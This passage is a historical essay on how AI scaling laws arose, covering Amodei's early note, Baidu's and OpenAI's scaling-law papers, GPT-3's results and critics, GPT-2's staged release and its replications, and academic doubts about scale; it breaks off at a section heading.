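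Amodei wrote his conclusion in a note on what he called the "Big Blob of Compute", which he described again to Patel in 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He claimed that clever techniques matter little and that only seven things matter much, including computing power, the amount and quality of data, and a training goal that can stay useful as the model grows. The others were mostly conditions for keeping the computation from running into trouble. The note was not specifically about language models.

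The only evidence for the contents of Amodei's note is his memory, and his accounts differ. In a 2023 interview, his list of factors included the number of parameters and a network's ability to draw on distant parts of its input. In a 2026 interview, it included the length of training instead. He placed the note close to the Transformer paper of June 2017 in the first interview. In the second, he dated it to 2017 but also said that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in June 2018. Either date would put the note before Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. But Amodei showed it to only a few people and had still not published it in 2023, so it could have influenced other companies only through what OpenAI did.

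His confidence seems to have come later than the note. In the 2026 interview he called scaling "a 50/50 thing" as of 2019. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, he said his group at OpenAI recognized scaling in 2019 and 2020 and was "among the first" to do so. OpenAI did not start out with a settled belief in scale either. In an early email that OpenAI later published, the writer said nobody could yet build AI because "key ideas" were missing. Massive computer clusters were well worth having, the writer added, but "they play a less important role". If one of the strongest believers gave scaling even odds in 2019, it is not surprising that people elsewhere saw similar curves and kept their budgets as they were.

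### "AI and compute"

Amodei published one argument about scale before GPT-2. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), he and his colleague Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems since 2012. They found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold in all. At the pace of Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, it would have grown sevenfold. They recommended "preparing for the implications of systems far outside today's capabilities".

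Unlike Baidu's trend, this one measures how much computation developers used, not how much better their systems became. It also compares systems built for unrelated tasks, from recognising images to playing Go, so nobody could have used it to calculate what a larger language model would achieve. OpenAI itself cautioned that massive computation "sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms".

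But it does show that the largest training runs were growing very fast before anyone at OpenAI had measured a scaling law for language models. Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from Amodei's. Two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this speed would soon become unaffordable. That objection was reasonable if spending stayed within ordinary research budgets, but it was less of an obstacle to a company that could raise billions of dollars.

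### Whether the law was a multiple discovery

Sociologists have studied multiple discovery for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), listed 148 cases, including the calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed separately. They argued that once the necessary knowledge exists and enough able people are at work, an invention does not depend on any one of them. Robert Merton, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), thought multiple discovery was the norm, and that many discoveries appear to have only one discoverer because rivals drop their work when they learn that someone has beaten them.

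Researchers at Bell Labs had a formula in 1993 for how performance improves with more data. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed in 2017 that such formulas hold across many tasks, and Rosenfeld and colleagues added model size in 2019. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues credit the foundations of scaling laws to Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and "soon after" to Kaplan and colleagues.

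However, these groups did not work independently. Rosenfeld and colleagues discuss the Baidu paper at length, and OpenAI's scaling-laws paper cites both. Some researchers also worked at both Baidu and OpenAI. Besides Amodei, they include Rewon Child, who did speech research at Baidu before working on the code for OpenAI's scaling-laws paper, and Heewoo Jun, one of Hestness's co-authors, who moved to OpenAI and worked on Jukebox. The results from 2017 to 2020 are therefore closer to a single line of research across several institutions than to separate discoveries in Merton's sense.

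Any delay depends on whether this line of research would have continued without the founders of Anthropic. If they had merely never worked at OpenAI, Amodei would still have worked at Baidu, and Baidu's 2017 paper would presumably still have appeared. If Amodei had never entered the field, the answer depends on how much his early experiments led his colleagues to study scaling, which is unclear from the published accounts. The MIT group's formula for model size and data would probably have appeared in either case, unless the Baidu paper had never been published.

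People from Baidu also took their experience to OpenAI's rivals. Sharan Narang, the second author of the 2017 paper, went to Google, where he worked on T5 and later helped announce PaLM. Mostofa Patwary, another author of the 2017 paper, went to Nvidia, as did Jared Casper and Bryan Catanzaro, who had worked on Deep Speech 2 with Amodei. Baidu had hired Catanzaro from Nvidia, according to Huxiu. Patwary, Casper and Catanzaro wrote Nvidia's paper on its 8-billion-parameter language model of 2019 with three others. So at least one group of Baidu veterans was building very large language models before OpenAI published its scaling laws, although Nvidia had its own commercial reasons to do so.

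None of these efforts before 2020 took up as much of a company's resources as GPT-3 did. Kantrowitz, who interviewed more than two dozen people, including Amodei and some of his colleagues and competitors, reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50 to 60 percent of its computing power for GPT-3, which fits Huxiu's unsourced account. Of the people who had seen the pattern by 2017, only Amodei is on record as having led a project on that scale by 2020. Without the founders, a usable formula for model size and data would still have been published by September 2019, but someone would have had to pay to test whether it held for a network thousands of times larger.

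## What the 2020 scaling-laws paper and GPT-3 showed

OpenAI paid to test the formulas in its scaling-laws paper at a much larger scale. It had fitted them to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large, and its loss was close to the predicted trend. Whether this sped up other developers depends on what the two papers showed that earlier work had not, and on whether those findings were a good enough reason to spend millions of dollars.

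### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20 million web documents with about 23 billion tokens. To get pages that somebody had found worth reading, OpenAI took only those linked from Reddit posts that other users had given at least three points. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The researchers also varied the amount of text, the shape of the network and the number of tokens per training step.

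The loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute. Each law holds only while the other two quantities are not in short supply, and the law for compute also assumes that the developer chooses the best model size for each budget. Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for a day, and training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them.

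| Quantity | Predicted loss | Range over which the law held | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | A factor of about a million | Loss falls by about 16 percent |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | A factor of more than a hundred | Loss falls by about 20 percent |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | A factor of about a hundred million | Loss falls by about 11 percent |

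For example, the first formula gives a loss of 2.74 for a model with 150 million parameters and 2.30 for one with 1.5 billion. The tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. Another tenfold increase would again lower the loss by about 16 percent, which would be a smaller absolute reduction. The constants in the formulas have no deeper meaning because they depend on how the software splits text into tokens. The exponents matter more because they determine how much a developer's spending lowers the loss.

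Most other details of the Transformer's design made little difference. With the number of parameters held fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers. Developers could therefore choose whatever shape ran best on their chips.

This finding does not extend to every kind of network. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, the leading recurrent networks before the Transformer. These did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a model has more context to use. The choice of architecture still mattered, but once a developer had adopted the Transformer, enlarging it helped more than refining it.

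The models also improved on text unlike their training data, such as books and Wikipedia. Their loss on this text stayed higher than on the training data by a nearly constant amount as both fell, so they were not just learning the peculiarities of pages that Reddit users like. But the researchers had no theory of why any of these laws held, and wrote that this made it hard to say "in what circumstances they can be trusted".

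### Larger models rather than more text

The paper's most consequential advice was about how to use more compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of training text as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text.

At first sight this conflicts with the table above, where data has a larger exponent than parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out the apparent contradiction and notes that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Another of Kaplan and colleagues' formulas makes the reason clearer. It gives the loss of a model with N parameters after S training steps, when there is plenty of text and S is adjusted for the batch size:

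loss ≈ (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The second term shrinks quickly, from about 0.31 after 10,000 steps to 0.05 after 100,000. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first term is about 2.28 however long training lasts. Beyond 100,000 steps, more training can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.05, while a model ten times as large could eventually lower it by 0.37. The large exponent for data in the table describes the separate problem of overfitting, in which the model learns its training examples too specifically once the developer runs out of different text.

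Researchers at the time usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that it was better to stop when the loss was still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2 percent of that model's eventual loss, this reached the same loss with 65 percent less compute, using a model 2.7 times as large. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". DeepMind showed in 2022 that this advice put too much of the compute into model size, but in 2020 it was the best published estimate.

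Baidu's earlier word-prediction results had suggested that language models would run out of text, since a network a thousand times larger would need roughly 22,000 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues also found that data could grow more slowly than the model without causing overfitting. By their formula, a thousandfold larger model needs about 170 times as much text. Although the two groups did not measure quite the same thing, OpenAI's results removed a practical obstacle to scaling, because they suggested that the text already on the web would last for a long time.

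The new law was useful for budgeting because it started from compute. The MIT formula of 2019 could predict the error of a given network on a given dataset, but a company starts with a budget, which buys a certain amount of compute. OpenAI's formulas converted that amount into a model size, a quantity of text and an expected loss before the company booked any chips.

Kaplan and colleagues warned that their forecast would eventually break down. If a developer followed their advice far enough, the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed for so little text, so the two laws could not both be right. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, but said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute,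 so it was already within the range where the formulas might fail.

### How OpenAI built GPT-3

GPT-3 is the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens and kept GPT-2's design, except for sparse attention in some layers. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,400 words.

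Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and trained a simple classifier to pick out pages that resembled its better sources. It then removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes, or about 410 billion tokens. It added WebText2, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia, and sampled the better sources disproportionately often during training. Wikipedia supplied 3 percent of the training text. Training covered it more than three times, but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

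OpenAI followed the scaling-laws paper in favoring larger models over more data when it trained GPT-3. Facebook's 2019 model RoBERTa-Large had 355 million parameters and trained on about 2 trillion tokens. One of the smaller versions of GPT-3 had 2.7 billion parameters but used about the same compute, because it trained on much less text. OpenAI did not follow the paper's formula exactly, since for the compute GPT-3 used, the formula recommends a model larger than GPT-3, with roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the assumed batch size.

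The estimate of $5 million for the training run is at the low end. Others put the final run at about $12 million, and the whole project, including preliminary experiments and failed runs, at several times as much. Training was expensive even for OpenAI. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove from the training text any passages that also appeared in their planned tests, but they later found that a bug had left some in. Training the model again would have cost too much, so they rescored GPT-3 using only the questions that had not leaked, and its results on most tests changed little.

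With GPT-3, the trend in loss covered a hundred times more compute than in the scaling-laws paper, and Brown and colleagues saw only a slight departure from it, "if any". This was the first public evidence that the law held for a training run costing millions of dollars.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether a lower loss would translate into better performance on real language tasks, and Brown and colleagues set out to test this. They gave GPT-3 tasks in three ways, none of which changed its parameters. In the zero-shot setting, the model received only a written instruction or the question. In the one-shot setting, it also received one worked example. In the few-shot setting, it received as many examples as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt.

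The table shows some of the results in percent, along with the best earlier results that Brown and colleagues list. The CoQA score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA: answer general-knowledge questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
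| CoQA: answer questions about a text in a conversation | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Winogrande: work out what a pronoun refers to | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| Natural Questions: answer detailed factual questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE-h: answer high-school reading questions | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

These results were uneven. GPT-3 beat the previous record on TriviaQA, which belonged to a fine-tuned system that could also search through 21 million documents. But it was far behind on the reading questions, and it did no better than chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Across 42 tests, however, the average score rose steadily with model size. It rose faster in the few-shot setting than in the zero-shot one, which showed that larger models also got more out of the examples in their prompts.

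On a few tasks, the improvement was sudden. In the few-shot setting, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems only about half the time and all other kinds less than 10 percent of the time. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because fewer than 1 percent of the three-digit addition problems appeared in the training text and GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one.

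A smooth fall in loss can produce jumps of this kind if a task has many steps. The commenter janus gave an example in response to *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist (2021). Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90 percent of the time will almost never succeed. At 99 percent it succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent about 90 percent of the time. nostalgebraist thought this might explain the arithmetic results.

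GPT-3's prose was also hard to tell from a journalist's. Brown and colleagues showed people short news articles, half of them written by a model. Readers judged correctly 76 percent of the time with the smallest version of GPT-3 and 52 percent of the time with the largest, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called the model's behaviour surprising and noted that GPT-2 had mostly lacked the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), workshop participants found it remarkable that these abilities came merely from more parameters and more data, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. Both reports record reactions to what GPT-3 could do, and a scaling curve alone would probably not have produced them.

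### Whether GPT-3 was only a larger GPT-2

Some people who knew these models well were unimpressed by GPT-3. In late May 2020, nostalgebraist (2020) wrote in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* that the new model was "just a bigger GPT-2". In this view, GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what a much larger Transformer could do when people did not yet know. "Now everyone knows," nostalgebraist wrote. Several groups had since made Transformers larger still, and nostalgebraist saw GPT-3 as one more step in the series.

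If that was true, other developers had little to learn from GPT-3, and its effect on them should have been small. The series of models gives this argument some support. The largest dense language model had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 and 17 billion in February 2020, an elevenfold increase in a year. At the same pace, someone would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, less than a year after OpenAI did. But such a trend continues only if somebody pays for the next model, which was expensive. The earlier increases had not convinced everyone, either. When Microsoft's model doubled the size of Nvidia's, its score on LAMBADA rose by only 1.5 percentage points, and a group of academic researchers cited this as a reason to doubt that making models even larger was the way forward. GPT-3 then gained another 8 points in the zero-shot setting with ten times the parameters, or about 2.4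 points per doubling, so at least on this test, larger models were still bringing improvements.

nostalgebraist later withdrew part of the criticism. The remark that this was about the least interesting Transformer paper imaginable in 2020 was "just wrong, even as hyperbole", because GPT-3 covered a much larger jump in scale than its predecessors, and it was valuable to know what happened over such a jump even if the answer was nothing new. The original post had also treated it as settled that large Transformers are fundamentally like small ones. The author still believed this but now said that it clearly had not been a consensus. For the question of OpenAI's influence, this is the more important retraction. A well-informed enthusiast had assumed that everybody already accepted the lesson of GPT-3, and on reflection found that they had not.

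GPT-3's similarity to GPT-2 also made its results more informative. Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether the ability to learn from a prompt would grow with scale, and they left out several recent improvements that would probably have raised the scores. One was using the text on both sides of a gap, which helps with tasks that require comparing two passages. If OpenAI had changed both the design and the size, nobody could have told which change caused the improvement.

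Other parts of the criticism have held up better. nostalgebraist still found the few-shot results numerically weak, and thought the paper was mostly about matching what older models could already do. On SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model with about one five-hundredth as many parameters, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning. A company that wanted a model for one task could reasonably conclude that BERT-Large was the better buy. GPT-3's advantage was that it needed far fewer examples than the 125,000 used to fine-tune BERT-Large. That mattered most to developers who wanted one model for every task, including tasks nobody had collected data for.

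nostalgebraist also doubted that the model was really learning from its prompts. Brown and colleagues gave it 50 solved sums before each arithmetic problem, and it is hard to see what the fiftieth could teach that the forty-ninth had not. An informal experiment by janus supports this doubt. Asked to sort a list of five numbers, GPT-3 succeeded 28 percent of the time with a plain description of the task and 50 percent with ten examples. With no examples but a prompt written like programming documentation, it succeeded 76 percent of the time. At least in this case, the model already had the ability, and the prompt only had to bring it out. Brown and colleagues themselves said they did not know how often GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt and how often it recognizes one from training. Either way, the published scores were a poor guide to what the model could do. Someone who had only read the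 paper could easily underestimate it.

nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompts in practice and was "blindsided" when OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 as a service. The company had meant the prompts as a way for people to use the model, and this careful reader had taken them for a laboratory demonstration.

### Why the same curves could look like a bad investment

A reader could have accepted every result and still decided against spending more. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". The graphs in the 2020 paper look like steep, steady progress because both axes are logarithmic and the software has stretched them to fill the frame. On the compute graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold.

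Ord restates the law by defining accuracy as one divided by the loss. Since the loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, or one twentieth, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy:

compute = k × accuracy²⁰

with k a constant. Doubling the accuracy multiplies the compute by 2²⁰, which is about a million. For parameters the power is 13 and for data 11. Computer scientists seldom meet practical methods with powers above 3, and they would normally take a power of 20 as a sign that the method does not work for large problems. Better algorithms reduce k, but by Ord's account they leave the exponent alone.

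GPT-3 needed about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, an increase that the compute law predicts will lower the loss by about 19 percent. In early 2020, for a company with other projects to run, this was not obviously a good use of its chips, and a manager there had no published formula for working out what a 19 percent lower loss would be worth.

Using the inverse of the loss as a measure of quality has a weakness, however. The loss can never reach zero, so its distance from the lowest possible loss may matter more than the loss itself. Kaplan and colleagues made this point and guessed, with great uncertainty, that the floor might be around 1.7. If so, going from 2.0 to 1.85 lowers the loss by less than 8 percent but removes half of the error that any model could remove. The curves then look less discouraging, but the value of a given improvement depends on a floor that nobody had measured.

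Ord attributes the enthusiasm of people such as Amodei and Sutskever more to money than to the measure. The largest training runs still cost far less than a big company could afford, so spending could rise by a factor of thousands. If the result might be a system able to do much of the work that people do, even a very inefficient route to it could pay off. Financial returns might also grow much faster than accuracy. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, adds that the compute in the law is an abstract amount of work, so the resources a developer actually needs also depend on how efficiently it can do that work. A believer in scaling in 2020 could expect reaching the same point on the curve to become cheaper every year.

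None of these reasons comes from the scaling laws, so two laboratories with the same graph could disagree about them. This is easy to miss now because, as *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) observes, people tend to regard scaling laws as obvious and almost trivial. In 2020, even Brown and colleagues, in the GPT-3 paper, expected that making text predictors larger would probably "hit limits" at some point, and that developers would have to add something else, such as learning from human judgements or from images. They described very large language models only as a possible "important ingredient" of general language systems.

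## GPT-2's staged release and public attention to scale

OpenAI's language models made headlines almost a year before the scaling-laws paper. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, which was unusual for an AI laboratory. The resulting argument lasted until November and was mostly about whether publishing such a model was safe. If people at other laboratories also concluded that larger models were worth building, OpenAI was influencing them well before 2020.

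### The model and its four releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It chose the pages by the same rule about Reddit links that it later used for the scaling-laws experiments. In one sample, the model continued an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, adding quotes and details about a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI estimated that about half of the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were good.

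At first OpenAI released only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions and promised to discuss the policy again in six months. It did not announce a plan to release the others in stages until May.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the version released | OpenAI's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | People might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Withholding it would give the field time to discuss the problem before others copied it. |
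| May | 355 million | The risk was much lower than with the full model, and many others could already train something similar. |
| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI had studied possible misuse with outside partners. It had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Readers found the text only slightly more credible than that of the August version. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and wanted to help people detect generated text. |

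In its early posts, OpenAI listed the three smaller models as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger models by November, but it completed its staged release anyway to provide one full test of the process.

Three of the seven people who wrote the February announcement later founded Anthropic: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team. Amanda Askell and Danny Hernandez, who also went to Anthropic, helped write the May update. Anthropic's future founders therefore had a larger part in the release policy than in the GPT-2 paper.

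### Safety as a reason to scale

Some of the same people have since said that they enlarged the models partly for safety research. In a recorded conversation between Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei said the whole reason for scaling was that "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its output, and a model has to write reasonably well before it can learn much from them. Christopher Olah added that the scaling work belonged to the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasting AI trends would get people to take both the team and the problem of safety seriously. Amodei agreed.

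If this is right, the founders had a motive for scaling that most laboratories lacked, which makes it somewhat less likely that someone else would have done the same work at the same time. It would also mean that a forecast meant to warn people about AI progress helped speed it up. But these recollections come from the heads of a company that presents itself as safety-focused, and they cover the scaling work in general, not GPT-2 in particular. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to build GPT-2. Alec Radford's first GPT had worked, and the GPT-2 announcement listed writing assistants, translation and speech recognition among the likely uses of the model's successors.

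### Two messages

OpenAI's February announcement contained a warning about misuse and a brief claim about scale. Most of the discussion of policy was about the warning. On scale, OpenAI wrote that "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data" and added that others had published similar hypotheses.

Comparing GPT-2 with the first GPT could not show that size alone had produced the improvement, because the training text had grown too. The technical paper's comparison of four sizes of GPT-2 was better evidence, and the staged release let anyone repeat it because the versions differed mainly in size. But the releases did not necessarily make scale look like a good investment. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Each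 version was about twice as large as the one before, but the second doubling added less than a third as much as the first. OpenAI cited this small gain as a reason to release the full model. Readers could also have taken it as a sign of diminishing returns to scale, although credibility ratings may stop rising long before a model stops improving.

### Who heard which message

The press mainly repeated OpenAI's warning. On the day of the final release, The Next Web's headline, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), referred back to the fears of February. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) mentioned both praise for the model's performance and concerns about fake news. MIT Technology Review's coverage of the August release had described how the staged process helped OpenAI anticipate malicious uses. Articles about a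 release naturally discuss release policy, so this coverage is weak evidence of what specialists had learned from the paper.

The warning also reached politicians and other laboratories. In June 2019 OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media, including text. DeepMind also discussed GPT-2 and publication norms for such models that June, according to a timeline OpenAI published in August. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) still used GPT-2 as its example of a staged release, a tactic that had started a debate but that some people still recommended.

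The best evidence of how researchers reacted comes from Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. Many of them objected to the staged release. They wanted to study the model themselves, and some resented that journalists had tried it first. Others thought OpenAI was exaggerating its achievement. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was now dangerous because its perplexity on one standard test was 0.8 lower than the previous record. Another wrote that the work was "straight down the middle" of mainstream language research.

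The joke used an unrepresentative test. GPT-2 lowered the record only from 18.3 to 17.5 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but from 46.5 to 35.8 on the Penn Treebank. It was not trained on either collection. Still, the reaction suggests why the claim about scale did not spread far among specialists. As Shevlane explains, a laboratory that calls its model dangerously capable is also claiming credit for a breakthrough, and researchers mostly responded to the claim for credit. They knew that GPT-2's method was not new, and some concluded that the result was not very new either. Someone who believed in scaling would have found it remarkable that an old method had achieved so much.

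People inside OpenAI took the model more seriously. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered it as "a very significant qualitative advance" over earlier language systems. Colleagues who tried it in 2018 urged the company not to release it before the American midterm elections. Cameron saw withholding the model as partly symbolic, a way to start changing publication habits before more dangerous systems arrived.

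Shevlane studied how researchers share risky work, not what they believed about scaling. His interviews are therefore good evidence of what people argued about in public, but an interviewee who had quietly decided to train larger models would have had little reason to mention it.

### The copies

The people who reproduced GPT-2 learned that they faced few obstacles. On 20 August 2019 OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released one. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access to it. On most tests their model was slightly worse than the original and better than OpenAI's second-largest version.

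The project used about $500,000 of computing time, which Google's cloud service provided for free. Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it. They trained ten models with small variations, and the first turned out to be the best. He thought someone who skipped the experiments and could wait more than a month might do it for under $10,000. They titled their announcement *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the barrier to entry was "realistically too low" for a staged release to work.

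Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, had announced his own copy in June. He estimated that it took him about 200 hours and $43,000 worth of computing time, also from Google. The secrecy attracted him. OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth", he said, and it was "much cooler to do something scary". He decided not to release his model after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, persuaded him that this would set a bad precedent. The model was in any case much weaker than GPT-2.

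Google had commercial reasons to be generous. Software for training a large model has to be adapted to particular chips, so each copy of GPT-2 trained on Google's chips made it easier for the next researcher to use those chips. Gokaslan called GPT-2 "really good marketing" for this hardware. But Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention.

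Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's staged release delayed the public availability of a model like GPT-2 by four to seven months. The AI start-up Hugging Face waited for OpenAI before releasing larger models. Nvidia trained a model five times as large as GPT-2 but, according to Cameron, kept it private to avoid bad publicity. These decisions concerned only the release of trained models, so a company could respect OpenAI's wishes completely and still train a larger model.

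### Whether GPT-2 made others build larger models

Several groups trained models like GPT-2 within months of the announcement. By June 2019, researchers at Facebook and Harvard had one with 1.4 billion parameters. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, started work in April on Grover, a similar model specialized in news articles, and published it in late May. They told Shevlane that they began the project after realizing how little they could do with the restricted access OpenAI offered. Salesforce, a business software company, released a 1.6-billion-parameter model in September. Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter model, which closely followed GPT-2's design, came six months after the announcement. Some of these projects, including Grover, would not have existed in the same form without GPT-2.

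However, most of these models were only about as large as GPT-2. A run costing tens of thousands of dollars, often on donated chips, is also far from a commitment to scale. Several of the groups were mainly interested in detecting fake text or controlling what the model wrote.

Other developers were also enlarging pretrained models before GPT-2 appeared. In October 2018 Google published BERT, which had about 345 million parameters. Unlike GPT-2, BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, and it matched or beat GPT-2 at many tasks other than writing. In January 2019 Google researchers described Transformer-XL, a related network that could use longer passages of text, and mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as a possible application. Cameron said this announcement influenced OpenAI's plans. People at OpenAI expected others to start discussing such systems soon and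 wanted to set the terms of the debate first.

OpenAI thought that Google was close behind. It could have been wrong, since Google's interest in generating text didn't necessarily mean it planned to build a huge model. But OpenAI's belief, together with BERT, suggests that models would have grown in 2019 even without GPT-2, perhaps with more of them following BERT's design. GPT-2's clearest effect was on which kind of model others copied. It may also have made Nvidia's project happen sooner, because Nvidia wanted to show off its hardware and now had a famous model to enlarge.

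### GPT-3 and its API

OpenAI handled GPT-3 very differently. "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out," a senior employee told Shevlane, who reports that concern about the pace of progress towards general AI was one reason for the delay. The employee did not think the delay achieved much, since "it's months, it doesn't really count". Waiting was also uncomfortable because another laboratory might publish first. OpenAI wrote the paper to avoid hype, included a discussion of the model's weaknesses, and published it on 28 May 2020 without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results.

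The public hardly noticed GPT-3 for more than six weeks. Google searches for the model stayed at 1 to 2 percent of their eventual peak until 11 July, then rose quickly and peaked in the week of 19 July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. The rate rose from almost none at the start to about 900 tweets every three hours around 20 July.

The cause was the API (application programming interface), through which OpenAI let selected users send text to GPT-3 and receive its output without downloading the model. OpenAI intended it as a commercial product that would also let the company monitor and restrict use. The tweets with the most likes and shares came from early users who showed GPT-3 writing working software. These demonstrations were much easier to appreciate than tables of test scores, and unlike the GPT-2 debate, they drew attention to what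 the model could do. As a share of all Google searches, interest was highest in China, with South Korea second at about a third of China's level and the United States seventeenth. The Chinese figure should be treated with caution because China blocks Google, so the people who use it there are an unusual group.

Some researchers worried about AI risk thought OpenAI should have withheld the GPT-3 paper rather than the trained model. OpenAI kept the model to itself because it was expensive to reproduce, and published the paper because it seemed to contain few new ideas. But as Shevlane notes, the papers of 2020 showed many onlookers what a large increase in computing power could achieve. On this view, the paper could speed up other laboratories more than a copy of the model would.

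The timing of the publicity matters for judging the originators' influence. The originators could take much of the credit for the model and the paper, but the July surge also depended on a company willing to turn the model into a product and on users who found striking things to do with it. Search traffic is a poor guide to when rival laboratories took notice, however, because their researchers could read the paper on the day it appeared, and some may have heard about the model earlier from friends at OpenAI.

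## How far academic language researchers accepted scale, 2019 to 2022

By July 2020 people outside AI were sharing what GPT-3 had written for them. Many researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the academic field that studies how to get computers to handle human language, doubted that larger models were the way forward, and most still did two years later. Without OpenAI's example, their doubts could have delayed the commitment to scale considerably if the companies with the chips followed their judgment.

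People who objected to scale in these years made at least three claims. Some thought scale did not work, because larger models would soon stop improving or keep failing at things that matter. Some thought it worked but was not science, or did not produce understanding. Others thought it worked but that nobody should pursue it, because of what it costs and whom it harms. A company deciding whether to buy chips has reason to worry mainly about whether scale works, since a model can be profitable without understanding anything. The best-known academic critics mostly wrote about understanding and harm.

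### The octopus

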